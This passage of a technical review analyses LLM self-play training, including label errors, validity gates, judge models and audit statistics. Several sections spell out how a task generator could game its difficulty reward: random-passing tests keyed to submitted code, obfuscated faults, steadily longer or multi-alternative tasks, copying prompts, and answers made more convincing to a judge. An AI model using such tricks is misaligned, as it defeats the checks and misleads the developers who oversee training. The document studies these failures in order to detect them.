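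Suppose the question is "Book Lucia's for me and 3 friends on 12 May at 19:00". The right party size is 4, but a weak model might copy the 3. If the generator and solver share this weakness, the solver might answer 3 in six of eight attempts and 4 in the other two.

| Gold party size | Value grounding | Matching attempts | Difficulty reward | Agreement filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (wrong) | Passes | 6 of 8 | 1 | Probably keeps the task |
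| 4 (right) | Fails | 2 of 8 | 1 | May discard the task |

Both the filter and the grounding check then favour the wrong label over the right one. The coherence score offers little protection because it comes from the same solver.

A rough calculation shows how much the filter's usefulness depends on how often the solver repeats the generator's mistakes. Suppose 20% of the gold calls are wrong and the filter keeps 80% of the correct ones. If the solver rarely repeats the generator's mistakes and the filter keeps only 10% of the wrong calls, the share of wrong calls falls from 20% to 3%. If the solver usually repeats them and the filter keeps 70%, the share falls only to 18%. At 90%, it would rise to 22%, and the filter would do more harm than good. More attempts by the same solver wouldn't help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of how often it agrees with the generator,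 even when both are wrong.

When labels come entirely from the solver, most of them can end up wrong. In *AERO* (2026), which used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, only 35.06% of the majority-vote labels were correct by the last of five rounds. The paper attributes the decline in accuracy to harder tasks. That is plausible, but it doesn't make the decline less concerning, because self-play is meant to make tasks harder. Tool-R0 has a stronger check because two models have to agree on each label, but its published results include no direct measure of label accuracy.

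The benchmark results give only indirect evidence. When Acikgoz and colleagues extended training to five iterations, the smaller models peaked around the third and then levelled off or declined slightly, while the 3-billion-parameter model kept improving. They attribute this to the limited capacity of small models, but a growing number of shared errors would produce much the same pattern. Checking a few hundred gold calls from each iteration by hand would help to distinguish the two explanations.

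### Skill Self-Play's stricter gate

Huang and colleagues apply their gate to both the generator's reward and the solver's data. Half of their training tasks come from a generator that receives a "skill", a package of instructions, examples and checking code for one kind of task. Each of these tasks must pass three checks:

1. It follows the required schema.
2. It passes the skill's own checking code.
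3. The solver's attempts have a single majority answer, and it matches the gold answer.

A generator without a skill writes the other half of the tasks, which keeps the tasks varied. These tasks skip the second check. The generator's reward for a valid task is 1 − 2|s − ½|, where s is the solve rate. In each iteration, the solver trains on 8,000 valid tasks, the 4,000 with the highest rewards from each half.

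This gate would reject the taxi task if the checking code looked up the tool on the menu. But the third check has the same weakness as Tool-R0's filter. If six of ten attempts at the request for "me and 3 friends" give 3, a gold call with 3 is valid and earns 0.8. A gold call with the correct number, 4, is invalid and earns nothing, however good the question is. So the stricter gate can make a shared error worse, because the generator now loses its whole reward when it writes the correct label.

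The results are good, but they don't isolate the effect of the gate because none of the ablations keeps the skills and removes the gate. On tool use, Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 60.2% to 66.7%, compared with 64.1% for self-play that filtered tasks afterwards but had no skills. Ministral-3-8B rose from 20.7% to 63.6%, while the version without skills stayed at 20.8% because the model could hardly write a valid task unaided. A gate alone is useless for such a model, since a gate can only select from the tasks the model has written.

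In one ablation, Huang and colleagues kept using the original solver for the third check and for measuring difficulty, and the average fell by 3.0 points. Apparently, an outdated solver is poorly suited to selecting training tasks for the current one. For logic puzzles, they used a deterministic checker, so they didn't need the solver to verify the answers.

### What strictness costs

A strict gate can leave the solver with very few new tasks. In the Python experiment by Pu and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the generator's proposals entered the pool late in training, or about one of the 128 proposed at each step. The solver learned quickly for the first 160 steps, learned more slowly from old tasks until about step 440, and then stopped improving.

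Loosening the gate did not increase the share of admitted tasks, even with leaks of up to 20%. Pu and colleagues therefore blame a separate requirement, that tasks match the solver's level, and recommend changing the curriculum or adding tasks from outside. In Code-as-Task, by contrast, the validity checks themselves rejected most candidates, and only 5.2% survived.

How well a gate works also depends on how many sound tasks it rejects. In Tool-R0, a gold call to a tool that isn't on the menu is always a defect, so the menu lookup would make a good gate, as would the check for required parameters. Value grounding would make a bad gate because it would remove requests with "two passengers" or "tomorrow" from the training data, whereas as a score it only discourages them.

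## How generators satisfy the checks with bad tasks

A task can parse, run, and have both a correct answer and the target solve rate, yet teach the solver nothing. Wei and colleagues argue in an appendix on Self-play SWE-RL that a sufficiently capable generator could earn its highest reward by writing only such tasks. Another group has since observed a milder version of the problem in longer training runs.

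### Tasks that set their own solve rate

In chess or Go, long self-play produces strong players because neither side can change the rules. A generator, however, writes part of the rules whenever it writes a task. The argument has three premises:

1. The generator's reward for a valid task depends on the solver only through the solve rate.
2. Some solve rate p\* gives the highest expected reward. In Self-play SWE-RL, with eight attempts per bug, it is about 0.26.
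3. The generator can write a task that the solver passes with probability p\*, whatever the solver does.

If all three hold, the generator can keep earning its highest reward even if the solver never improves. The first two hold at least roughly wherever the solve rate determines the difficulty reward, so the argument depends on the third.

The simplest way to meet the third premise is to write a test that ignores the solver's repair and passes at random 26% of the time. The solver's rewards then don't depend on what it wrote, so its GRPO advantages are noise that averages to zero.

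A generator can make passing a matter of chance even when tests must be deterministic. The test can compute its "random" number from the text of the submitted code, so that the same code always gets the same result but different repairs pass or fail haphazardly. If the original code must pass, the test can recognise that code and let it through. If the generator can't touch the tests, it can plant a fault that makes the program fail at random, then obfuscate the whole project so that the solver can't find the fault. The solver's best response is then to change nothing, though this last strategy isn't strictly dominant because the solver could still make matters worse.

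| Bad task | What blocks it | How the generator could get around that |
|---|---|---|
| A test that passes at random | Grading the same repair several times | Compute the random number from the submitted code |
| A test that depends on the text of the repair | Restoring the project's own tests before grading | Put the same rule in the test script or the parser |
| A random fault in an obfuscated project | Inverse mutation testing, if some of the obfuscated files contain no fault | Plant a fault in every file |
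| One kind of task, made steadily longer | No check on a single task | Not needed |

Wei and colleagues describe computing the number from the code. The other workarounds can be inferred from their list of checks. The generator can use the parser because it writes both the script and the parser, and it can add extra faults because the checks set a minimum size for a bug but no maximum.

Absolute Zero's checks have a similar weakness. Suppose the generator writes a program that scrambles an integer through a thousand rounds of multiplication and remainders, then returns 0, 1, 2 or 3. The solver must find an input for which the program returns 2. The program imports nothing, runs without error and gives the same output every time, so it passes all three checks. A solver that can't run code has to guess, and is right about one time in four. With eight attempts, the expected difficulty reward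 is 0.65, almost the highest possible at any success rate.

This trick works only while the solver's guesses vary. If all eight attempts give the same input, the solve rate is zero or one, and the generator gets no reward. Likewise, in Tool-R0, the generator gets no reward for a request for a table on "12 May or 13 May, either is fine" if the solver always picks the same date.

### One difficulty dial

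A generator with less freedom can't fix the solve rate in advance, but it can adjust a single property of its tasks until the solve rate is right. Wei and colleagues call this the tunnel-vision challenger and give long multiplication as an example. In a hypothetical case, the solver multiplies two n-digit numbers by computing n² single-digit products, each correct with probability 0.99. It solves about 24% of 12-digit problems, since 0.99¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.24. If practice raises its accuracy to 0.999 per product, the generator can switch to 37-digit numbers, which brings the solve rate back to about 25%.

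The generator can also join several tasks into one and require the solver to get them all right. Joining two tasks that each have a solve rate of 0.5 gives a task with a rate of 0.25. Once the solver reaches 0.8 on each task, joining six gives a rate of 0.26.

All these tasks are well-posed, and Python computes their answers correctly. The solver learns something at first, but only about multiplication, and eventually it can't improve further while the generator's reward stays high. A program can detect this only by comparing tasks with one another.

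Wei and colleagues caution that a generator that doesn't know what setting it is in may never devise the best strategies, even if it is superintelligent. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a highly rewarded behaviour without such awareness, but only after the model has produced it at least once. A model instructed to plant a realistic bug is unlikely to write a test with a random result, but it is quite likely to write a task slightly longer than the last one. Turning a single dial, such as task length, is therefore probably the greater practical risk, because the generator can do it in small steps that each raise its reward.

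### Convoluted theorems in long training runs

The best evidence of such drift comes from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system, Self-Guided Self-Play, proves theorems in Lean. It trained for much longer than earlier systems, going through its target problems more than 230 times.

The solver tries to prove 3,323 target theorems. In each round, the generator is given each target that the solver hasn't yet proved and writes one simpler, related theorem for it. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts. The generator's difficulty reward is 1 − s, where s is the theorem's solve rate, but it is zero for theorems the solver never proves and for the 30% with the highest solve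 rates.

Wrong labels can't occur in this setting because the generator writes only the statement. If the statement is false, no attempt succeeds and the generator gets no reward.

Even so, when difficulty was its only reward, the generator drifted toward theorems with long, convoluted conclusions. After about four million outputs, most of them proof attempts, it began to supply many more theorems that the solver could train on. But the share with a conclusion of the form "A or B or C" rose to over 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long as a target's.

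Such theorems probably earn rewards because the solver has to prove only one of the alternatives but must first find one that it can prove. Each added alternative lengthens the search without adding any new mathematics, so the generator can adjust the difficulty by changing the number of alternatives. Bailey and colleagues don't report whether that number increased as the solver improved, which would directly test this explanation.

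### A third role that scores the theorems

To prevent the drift, Bailey and colleagues add a Guide, a frozen copy of the starting model that scores each new theorem. It rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. The score is

r_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

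but it is zero whenever complexity is 3 or 4. A relevant theorem (4) with a single clear conclusion and no redundant premises scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. A theorem with several unrelated alternatives scores zero, however relevant it is. The generator's reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty reward.

With the Guide, the new theorems stayed about the same length as the targets and had about as few alternatives. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets proved so far and used it to estimate the share at which each method would level off.

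| Generator | Effect on the targets |
|---|---|
| Trained with the Guide | Levels off at an estimated 67.1% |
| Trained without the Guide | Levels off at an estimated 65.5% |
| Not trained | Worse than both, but better than having no generator |
| Trained without the Guide and without seeing the targets | No better than having no generator |

The gap of 1.6 points is only a little larger than the uncertainty of the fit (a standard deviation of 1.1 points), although the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training. So the collapse is clear, but it hurt the solver only modestly. Even the generator that ended up writing convoluted theorems helped the solver more than a frozen one did. The collapse came late, and both trained generators presumably wrote reasonable theorems for much of the run, so the harm might grow in a longer run.

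After 6.3 million outputs, the full system's 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the targets than a related 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each.

Bailey and colleagues based the Guide's rubric on flaws they found by reading the theorems generated in a long test run. The final rubric penalises conclusions with many alternatives, for example. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can suppress a fault that people have already found. It is weaker evidence that a judge can suppress faults nobody has found yet, and Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems.

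*CompassPlay* adapted the same framework, and its gradient reward encouraged copying, which shows how easily another way to pass the checks with bad tasks can appear. By iteration 39, 77.5% of the eligible theorems were identical to the one in the prompt after a program standardised the names, compared with 0.27% under the difficulty reward. In the original system, a copy would usually earn nothing because the generator sees only theorems that the solver has failed to prove.

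Even with all the copying, the gradient reward led to slightly more proved targets than the difficulty reward (3.1 more on average). Penalising similarity to the prompt raised the difference to 13.6.

### The failures that Tool-R0's developers report

Acikgoz and colleagues attribute the rare reward hacking in Tool-R0 to small models following instructions imperfectly. They use the validity reward and a coherence score to limit it, but acknowledge that these may miss subtle failures. They don't give an example of a task they consider a hack.

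They expect stronger base models to reduce the problem, which seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' argument that a more capable generator is more dangerous. Both could be right, because a stronger model makes fewer careless mistakes, such as writing a gold call for June when the user said July, but is also better at finding tasks that earn reward without being useful.

Tool-R0's experiments can't show which effect is larger. The largest model has 3 billion parameters, and the generator in the main experiment trains on only 3,600 outputs (150 steps of 24 each). The convoluted theorems appeared after millions of outputs, though the two counts aren't directly comparable. A low rate of hacking in such a short run is weak evidence that the rate would stay low in a longer one.

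### What Tool-R0's judge measures

The coherence score comes from the current solver. It reads the question, the tool menu and the gold call and replies with a single integer from 1 to 5. A program converts a score of j to (j − 1)/4 and adds it to the generator's reward. The instructions define the scores as follows:

- **5:** a specific, realistic question, and a call that fully answers it
- **4:** a good question, and a call with minor issues
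- **3:** a vague or simple question, and a call that matches it
- **2:** a generic question, placeholder text or nonsense
- **1:** an unrelated call, or a question that is clearly a template error

Acikgoz and colleagues report that the average score stayed at 0.5 throughout training, though elsewhere they describe it as rising gradually. They take the stable average as confirmation that harder tasks remained valid. But 0.5 corresponds to a 3, the score for a vague or simple question. The average would also be 0.5 if half the tasks scored 5 and the other half failed with a score of 1.

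A flat average doesn't show that the judge can tell good tasks from bad ones. An untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model might give almost everything a 3, and then the score would have no effect on GRPO's advantages. The judge also changes whenever the solver gets new weights, so a 3 in the third iteration may not indicate the same quality as a 3 in the first. Having the judge score a few dozen tasks with deliberate errors, such as wrong months and swapped cities, would show how often it gives flawed tasks low scores.

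### Whether a judge brings back a hackable reward

Verifiable rewards became popular partly because models learn to exploit judge models. Adding a judge to the generator's reward brings back some of that risk, and an experiment in which a judge scored answers suggests the risk is serious.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then favoured the answers that the judge accepted. A separate program checked the answers against the correct ones, but neither the judge nor the training used its results. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded matches with the correct answer, the judge's acceptance rate didn't become inflated.

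Using more judges helped little. A panel of three models from different families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, even though it accepted an answer only if all three agreed. When Zhou used such a panel as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

Zhou made hacking more likely by suppressing the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. With reasoning allowed, accuracy started at 84%, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about nine points. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. The same limit applies to judged tasks. If 80% of the generated tasks are sound, a judge can overstate that share by at most 20 points.

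When told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one shown.

Tool-R0's judge sees the gold call and never gives its own answer, which is the setup that failed in this experiment. Tool-R0 could avoid this with little extra compute by checking the gold call against the solver's eight existing attempts at each task, which are independent in Zhou's sense because the solver doesn't see the gold call. But Zhou shows only that a judge that answers independently accepts wrong answers at most as often as it fails to solve the problem itself. If the solver gets a task wrong half the time, the check could still accept up to half of the wrong gold calls. Zhou's smallest judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, did slightly worse at picking correct programs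 when it had to commit to its own solution first.

A judge is much safer as an additional test of whether a task is natural or relevant than as the main evidence that its answer is correct. If the generator in Self-Guided Self-Play gets a bad task past the Guide, the solver practises on a useless theorem, but Lean has still checked the proof. If a bad task gets past Tool-R0's judge, the solver may learn a wrong gold call.

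### Real source material and limits on drift

Wei and colleagues propose keeping the generator close to large, varied collections of real code or documents, so that it writes tasks about things people have made. Self-Guided Self-Play partly tests this idea, because the target theorems serve as source material. When the generator didn't see the targets, its theorems were useless for proving them, so real material does give it a good starting point. But real material doesn't control what the generator writes. The generator that saw the targets but had no Guide still drifted into long lists of alternatives, and the obfuscated project is also real code.

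Tool-R0 draws a new domain and number of tool calls for every prompt, which helps keep the generator from writing only about restaurants. The generator can still adjust difficulty with a phrase that works in every domain, such as "Either date is fine", which suits a flight, a dental appointment or an insurance policy.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* tries to keep the generator from simply making problems bigger. After each iteration, it finds the problems of medium difficulty for the current solver and updates the generator's reward to favour similar structures. If those problems have become narrow in range, though, the updated reward will favour a narrow range of structures too.

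Another remedy is to limit how far the generator can move from its starting point. Wei and colleagues recommend that it stay close to the strategy in its instructions, while still learning to pass the checks and roughly judge difficulty. Tool-R0 penalizes movement away from a reference model, with a coefficient of 0.01. Such a penalty is better at preventing bizarre output than gradual exploits, such as adding alternatives to a theorem with "or", because "or" is common in theorems and one more alternative is never very improbable.

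A frozen generator can't drift, but in Self-Guided Self-Play the solver soon mastered most of the theorems a frozen generator could produce, which left fewer useful ones for training. A sensible compromise is to train the generator for a limited number of steps and continue only while its tasks still help the solver with problems from outside the loop.

Wei and colleagues also warn against using self-play to improve a model's natural language, because two models that train together can settle on conventions that users don't share. In Tool-R0, for instance, the generator might always write "next Friday" for the Friday of the following week. The solver would learn this and match the gold call, but then book the wrong day for users who mean the coming Friday. Tool-R0's checks would not detect the error because the two models agree, but testing the solver on requests written by people would reveal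 it.

### Warning signs to log during training

The generator's total reward is a poor sign of exploits because it also rises when tasks improve. The measurements below are more informative.

| What to log | Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Two gradings of the same attempt | The results differ. | The test, tool or program behaves randomly. |
| Solve rates of a weak and a strong model | Both have about the same medium rate on the same tasks. | Success depends on luck. |
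| Length, number of clauses and size of numbers | One of them keeps growing while the solve rate stays the same. | The generator is turning a single dial. |
| Similarity to the examples in the prompt | The share of near-copies rises. | The generator earns reward by copying. |
| Number of usable tasks, and results on fixed target problems | Only the number of tasks rises. | The tasks are hard in a way that doesn't help with the targets. |
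| The judge's scores, and a check hidden from the judge | Only the judge's scores rise. | The errors are becoming more convincing. |
| Spread of solve rates | Most are zero or one. | The solver's attempts have become too alike, or the tasks no longer suit it. |

Comparing a weak model with a much stronger one is the most direct way to detect a task whose solve rate doesn't depend on the solver's skill. The stronger model should repair a difficult bug more often, but if the test passes at random 26% of the time, both models will pass at about the same rate.

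When solve rates cluster at zero and one, the solver may be the cause. Bailey and colleagues tried training the solver with a different method, a relative of GRPO called CISPO, and its attempts at each theorem soon became nearly identical. It then proved a theorem either every time or never, so the generator received almost no reward and didn't learn. The final result was the same as without a generator. Logging the entropy of the solver's output, which measures how varied its word choices are, would reveal this problem earlier.

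Growing length is harder to interpret, because good tasks also become longer. Acikgoz and colleagues present the longer tasks in Tool-R0's third iteration as progress, but the convoluted theorems would also have looked like progress if judged only by their length and solve rate. Results on a fixed set of outside problems can help distinguish progress from needless complexity, as long as the generator's reward doesn't depend on those results.

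## Judging whether the finished tasks are good

Logs can reveal problems during training, but researchers still have to judge the generator's tasks afterwards. They usually look at the solver's scores on benchmarks from outside the loop. These scores measure how much the solver learned but not why, and a solver can improve even when many of the tasks are bad. Ablations, which remove one part of a system and retrain it, help to find the cause. To estimate how many tasks are wrong, people have to read a random sample of them.

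### Tool-R0's benchmark gains

Acikgoz and colleagues tested four models on five tool-use benchmarks. Their published averages don't quite match the individual scores, so the table also includes averages recalculated from those scores.

| Model | Published average | Recalculated average | Recalculated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.47 → 30.57 | 15.47 → 31.09 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.85 → 47.84 | 24.85 → 47.29 | 22.4 |
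| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.97 → 48.50 | 43.78 → 48.61 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.12 → 40.47 | 37.93 → 42.52 | 4.6 |

The gain for the 1.5B model is far too large to be explained by chance in which test questions were used. The gains at 3B are much smaller, and the 3B Qwen model finishes barely a point ahead of the 1.5B model despite starting 19 points ahead. On three of the five benchmarks, including SealTool, the trained 3B model scores lower than the trained 1.5B model.

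Acikgoz and colleagues explain the small gains at 3B by suggesting that small models approach their limits sooner, while larger ones need more iterations. Their longer runs are consistent with this explanation, because only the smaller models stopped improving after about three iterations. But it doesn't explain why a smaller model finished ahead on three benchmarks. Chance may partly explain this, because some of the tests are small. Every ToolAlpaca score is a multiple of 1/114, which implies 114 questions, so the 1.5B model's gain of 11.4 points there comes from 13 more correct answers.

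Self-play also seems to help prepare a model for other training. When Acikgoz and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on ToolACE, an existing tool-use dataset, after self-play, it reached 48.1%, compared with 44.71% for ToolACE alone. But that is only 0.3 points above the published result for self-play alone.

### The comparison with curated datasets

Acikgoz and colleagues also trained the same 1.5B model on four existing datasets. Tool-R0 had the highest average but came first on only one benchmark.

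| Training data | Average of five | SealTool | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-R0, no existing tasks | 47.3 | 83.0 | 38.4 |
| ToolRL, 4,000 tasks | 46.1 | 72.8 | 39.4 |
| ToolACE, 12,000 | 44.7 | 67.0 | 39.1 |
| Hammer, 210,000 | 43.7 | 68.7 | 37.5 |
| xLAM (from APIGen), 60,000 | 43.6 | 69.1 | 37.2 |

Without SealTool, Tool-R0 would be third. Coming this close without any existing tasks is still impressive, but the results don't support the claim that self-generated tasks are better than static human supervision. Language models wrote much of these datasets, so the experiment is not really a comparison with human teaching.

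The training methods also differ. The models trained on ToolACE, Hammer and xLAM learned to imitate fixed answers, while ToolRL and Tool-R0 used reinforcement learning (GRPO). ToolRL's 4,000 tasks come from those three datasets, yet it did better than the models trained on any one of them. This suggests that reinforcement learning, or the mixture of tasks, accounts for some of Tool-R0's advantage over those three models. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on how the choice of training data affects results on other tool-use datasets.

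ToolRL is therefore the fairest comparison, and Tool-R0's lead over it is only 1.2 points. Training the same system with a different random seed could plausibly change the result by that much. In *PRIOR* (2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to use tools, the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.19 points from one starting point and 1.08 from another, and it reached 3.36 on a single benchmark. If Tool-R0 and ToolRL each had a standard deviation of 1.08 points, the difference between single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.5.

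Acikgoz and colleagues say preliminary repeat runs showed low variance, but they give no numbers and promise a full analysis in the final version. Their later project page, which labels the work "COLM 2026 · Preprint", gives the same results and no error bars.

### Tests with the same blind spots as the reward

All five benchmarks compare the structure of the solver's call with that of a stored call, much as Tool-R0's training reward does. They were written independently of the generator, so they can expose a solver that has learned the generator's mistakes. But they can't show whether the solver can handle tool failures, because they don't run any tools.

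It is unclear how strictly the metric checks argument values. Acikgoz and colleagues say in one place that it checks names, parameters and values, and in another that it checks names, parameters and types. If it checks the types of values but not the values themselves, a flight booked for the wrong month would count as correct. It probably checks the values, because their error analysis includes wrong ones.

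*AgentRobustBench* (2026) shows how much a test can miss if its tools always work as expected. A 1.5B ToolRL model scored 0.704 under normal conditions, but 0.347 when tools returned server errors and 0.372 when their schemas changed. A 3B model trained with such disturbances scored lower under normal conditions (0.643) but higher with server errors (0.472). The models differ in size, so the difference may not come entirely from the training. Neither model is Tool-R0, but Tool-R0 also trains without working tools, and there is no reason to expect it to handle errors better.

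The test prompt can also affect scores. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) added a few instructions to the system prompt for multi-turn conversations, which improved Qwen3-4B's score about as much as reinforcement learning typically does. Changing how the prompt presented the earlier conversation moved scores by 6–8 points. They tested these prompt changes only on conversations. Scores on single requests were fairly stable across random seeds. Trying several prompts on the untrained model would help show whether a gain comes from self-play.

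Acikgoz and colleagues also argue that their generated tasks resemble the benchmarks more closely and evenly than the existing datasets do. But they chose the tool menu sizes to mimic evaluation benchmarks, so some of the resemblance is by design. A similarity score also can't detect a wrong gold call. The flight and hotel task, for example, would look just as similar to a travel benchmark if its dates were in July.

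### Self-play SWE-RL on real bug reports

The evidence for Self-play SWE-RL is stronger because its evaluation differs more from its training. The solver trained on generated bugs, with test code as its instructions, and Wei and colleagues then evaluated it on real software problems described in ordinary language. Their 32-billion-parameter model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified (500 human-checked problems) and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro (731 problems). They estimate the paired standard error on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points, so the gain on that benchmark is roughly five times the standard error.

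Throughout the 150 training steps, self-play also outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning that used human-written problem descriptions and tests. Both methods used the same software projects and training settings. This is a better comparison than Tool-R0's, but it covers only one base model and doesn't show which method would do better in a longer run.

Wei and colleagues tried training each role alone. A model trained only to write bugs became worse at repairing real ones. A model trained only to repair bugs, using valid, solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs with duplicates removed, did better than the bug-writing model but worse than full self-play. So tasks can pass every check and still be less useful than tasks written for the current solver.

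Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to new bugs appearing as the model changes. Practice in writing bugs could also help, because the model has to explore a project and find out what its tests cover. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but training a repair-only model on fresh bugs from a separate generator that keeps learning could.

### Whether self-play teaches anything new

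A higher benchmark score can mean that the solver has learned to do something new, or that it now succeeds more often at things it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 10%, and its average pass@64 is 99.9%. After training, it solves one problem 80% of the time and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 rises to 40%, but its average pass@64 falls to 50%.

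*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* looked for this pattern in the 3B and 7B coder models trained with Absolute Zero, using programming and mathematics problems. The trained models did better than the base models when given few attempts but worse when given many, though the drop with many attempts was not statistically significant. The results suggest that self-play mainly made existing abilities more reliable, but they don't show that it destroyed any.

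The paper also argues formally that Absolute Zero can't find solutions outside the base model's support, meaning those to which the base model gives zero probability. This limit excludes little, because language models give almost every text a probability above zero. A solution that appears once in a billion attempts is within the support, and training that made it common would in practice give the model a new ability. Pass@k can't rule this out beyond the largest k tested.

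Greater reliability is valuable in itself, because someone booking a table needs the agent's first call to be right. But if self-play mostly brings out existing abilities, its gains should eventually stop unless something new enters the loop. Tool-R0's early saturation is consistent with this, and Acikgoz and colleagues describe its gains in small models as unlocking latent capabilities. They report no pass@k results that would test the idea.

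The same study of Absolute Zero tested whether the generator's tasks became harder. It took 800 deduction tasks from different points in training and gave the trained 7B model and its base model eight attempts at each. Later tasks had lower solve rates and drew longer answers. Using fixed models keeps the solver from improving along with the generator. This test works well here because Python supplied the answers. In Tool-R0, a falling solve rate could also mean that more gold calls were wrong.

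### The drop with shared weights

Giving the generator and solver one set of weights had the largest effect in Tool-R0's ablations, lowering the average by 17.42 points. The solver still beat the untrained model by 5.6 points, but it scored 11 points lower than when the generator was never trained. Acikgoz and colleagues conclude that separate weights are essential for tool use, because conflicting updates make the model forget what it has learned.

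Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL both share weights and still improve, so separation isn't essential for self-play in general. Several differences could explain why sharing hurt Tool-R0 so much:

- **Model size.** Tool-R0's ablation used a 1.5B model. The Absolute Zero models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the Self-play SWE-RL model had 32 billion. A larger model may have more room for both roles.
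- **Training schedule.** Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL update the model on both roles together. Tool-R0 normally trains the roles in turn. If the shared version kept this schedule, each phase could have undone part of the last one.
- **Source of the answers.** Python and human-written tests don't depend on the model's weights. Tool-R0's gold calls do, and sharing weights may have made more of them wrong, as it did with the labels in R-Zero.

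The schedule seems the easiest explanation to test. One could train the shared 1.5B model on mixed batches from both roles and see how much of the 17.42 points it recovers. Repeating the test at 3B would show whether size matters, and checking a sample of gold calls by hand would show whether the labels had worsened.

### The missing ablations

In Tool-R0, the format reward, validity reward, coherence score and agreement filter are supposed to keep bad tasks out. None of the four published ablations removes any of them, so their individual contributions are unknown.

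In the published results, training the generator on format, validity and coherence alone raised the solver's average by 1.89 points over an untrained generator. That is not much more than the difference one might expect from noise between two single runs.

The checks may still matter, especially when the generator is also trying to write hard tasks, because a broken task can look difficult. Removing the validity reward while keeping the difficulty reward could reduce performance by much more than 1.89 points. It could also reduce it by less, since the filter might remove most of the same tasks anyway.

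A useful experiment would compare the full system with one that lacks the validity reward, one that lacks only value grounding, and one that replaces the menu and parameter rewards with a strict gate. Each version would need several training runs. With three runs per version and a standard deviation of 1.08 points, the 95% interval for the difference between two versions would be about ±2.5 points, so small effects would remain uncertain. Measuring the share of faulty tasks in each version would also help, because a check could improve the tasks substantially without changing the benchmark average.

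### An audit by hand

Acikgoz and colleagues name the lack of reliable automatic measures of task quality as a key bottleneck. They print only two generated tasks, which they chose to illustrate progress, so nobody can estimate an error rate from them. The labelling study of Code-as-Task shows how much people can learn by reading even 50 tasks per version. For Tool-R0, an audit could work as follows:

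1. **Draw the sample after filtering.** Choose tasks at random from the 2,000 that the solver actually trains on, separately for each iteration. A smaller sample of rejected tasks would show whether the filter removes many good ones.
2. **Write down the rules.** Use the faults that a generated task can have: unreadable, impossible, underspecified, wrongly labelled, trivial or repetitive. Decide borderline cases in advance, such as whether "first week of July" is specific enough for a departure date. A task can have more than one fault.
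3. **Answer before looking.** Each reader sees the question and menu, writes the right call or notes that there isn't one, and only then sees the gold call. Readers should not know the iteration or solve rate, because either could influence their judgement.
4. **Compare every value.** In *Agent Seer*, which describes a pipeline for generating tool-use scenarios, wrong argument values were the main fault among imperfect scenarios. Metrics that only match names can't see them.
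5. **Look beyond the single task.** To find repetition, compare each sampled task with the most similar ones in the whole training set. To find trivial tasks, look at the solve rate after finishing the other labels.
6. **Have two people label every task independently.** Record how often they agree, then let a third person settle the disagreements.

Agreement can look better than it is when most tasks are sound. Suppose two people label 300 tasks. Both call 255 sound and 24 faulty, and they disagree on 21. They agree on 93%, but given how often each person uses the two labels, they would agree on about 80% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

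κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If one person marks 36 tasks as faulty and the other 33, κ is (0.930 − 0.796)/(1 − 0.796), or about 0.66. That is decent agreement, but the rules probably need work. The 21 disputed tasks are the best place to start, since a single unclear rule may have caused all the disagreements.

### How many tasks to read

Finding no faults in a small sample is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a share p of all tasks is faulty, the chance that n random tasks contain no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

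p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a reviewer checks 50 randomly chosen tasks and finds no faults, the 95% upper confidence limit on the fault rate is 5.8%. If the reviewer checks 300 and finds none, the limit is 1.0%. In a training set of 2,000 tasks, those limits mean up to about 116 and 20 faulty tasks, respectively. The limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of tasks checked, which gives 6% and 1%.

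When the sample does contain faults, the Wilson interval is a good choice because it works well for small samples and low rates.

| Tasks read | Faulty tasks | Estimated rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | up to 5.8% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | up to 1.0% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| 300 | 30 | 10% | 7.1% to 13.9% |

Reading 300 tasks would take each person 15 hours at three minutes per task. That is a modest amount of time for a training method whose main risk is unnoticed errors. A sample of 300 is enough to tell a 2% fault rate from a 10% one, but not always enough to detect a gradual decline in quality. If 10% of the 300 tasks sampled from the first iteration were faulty and 15% of the 300 from the third, the 95% interval for the increase would run from slightly below zero to about 10 percentage points.

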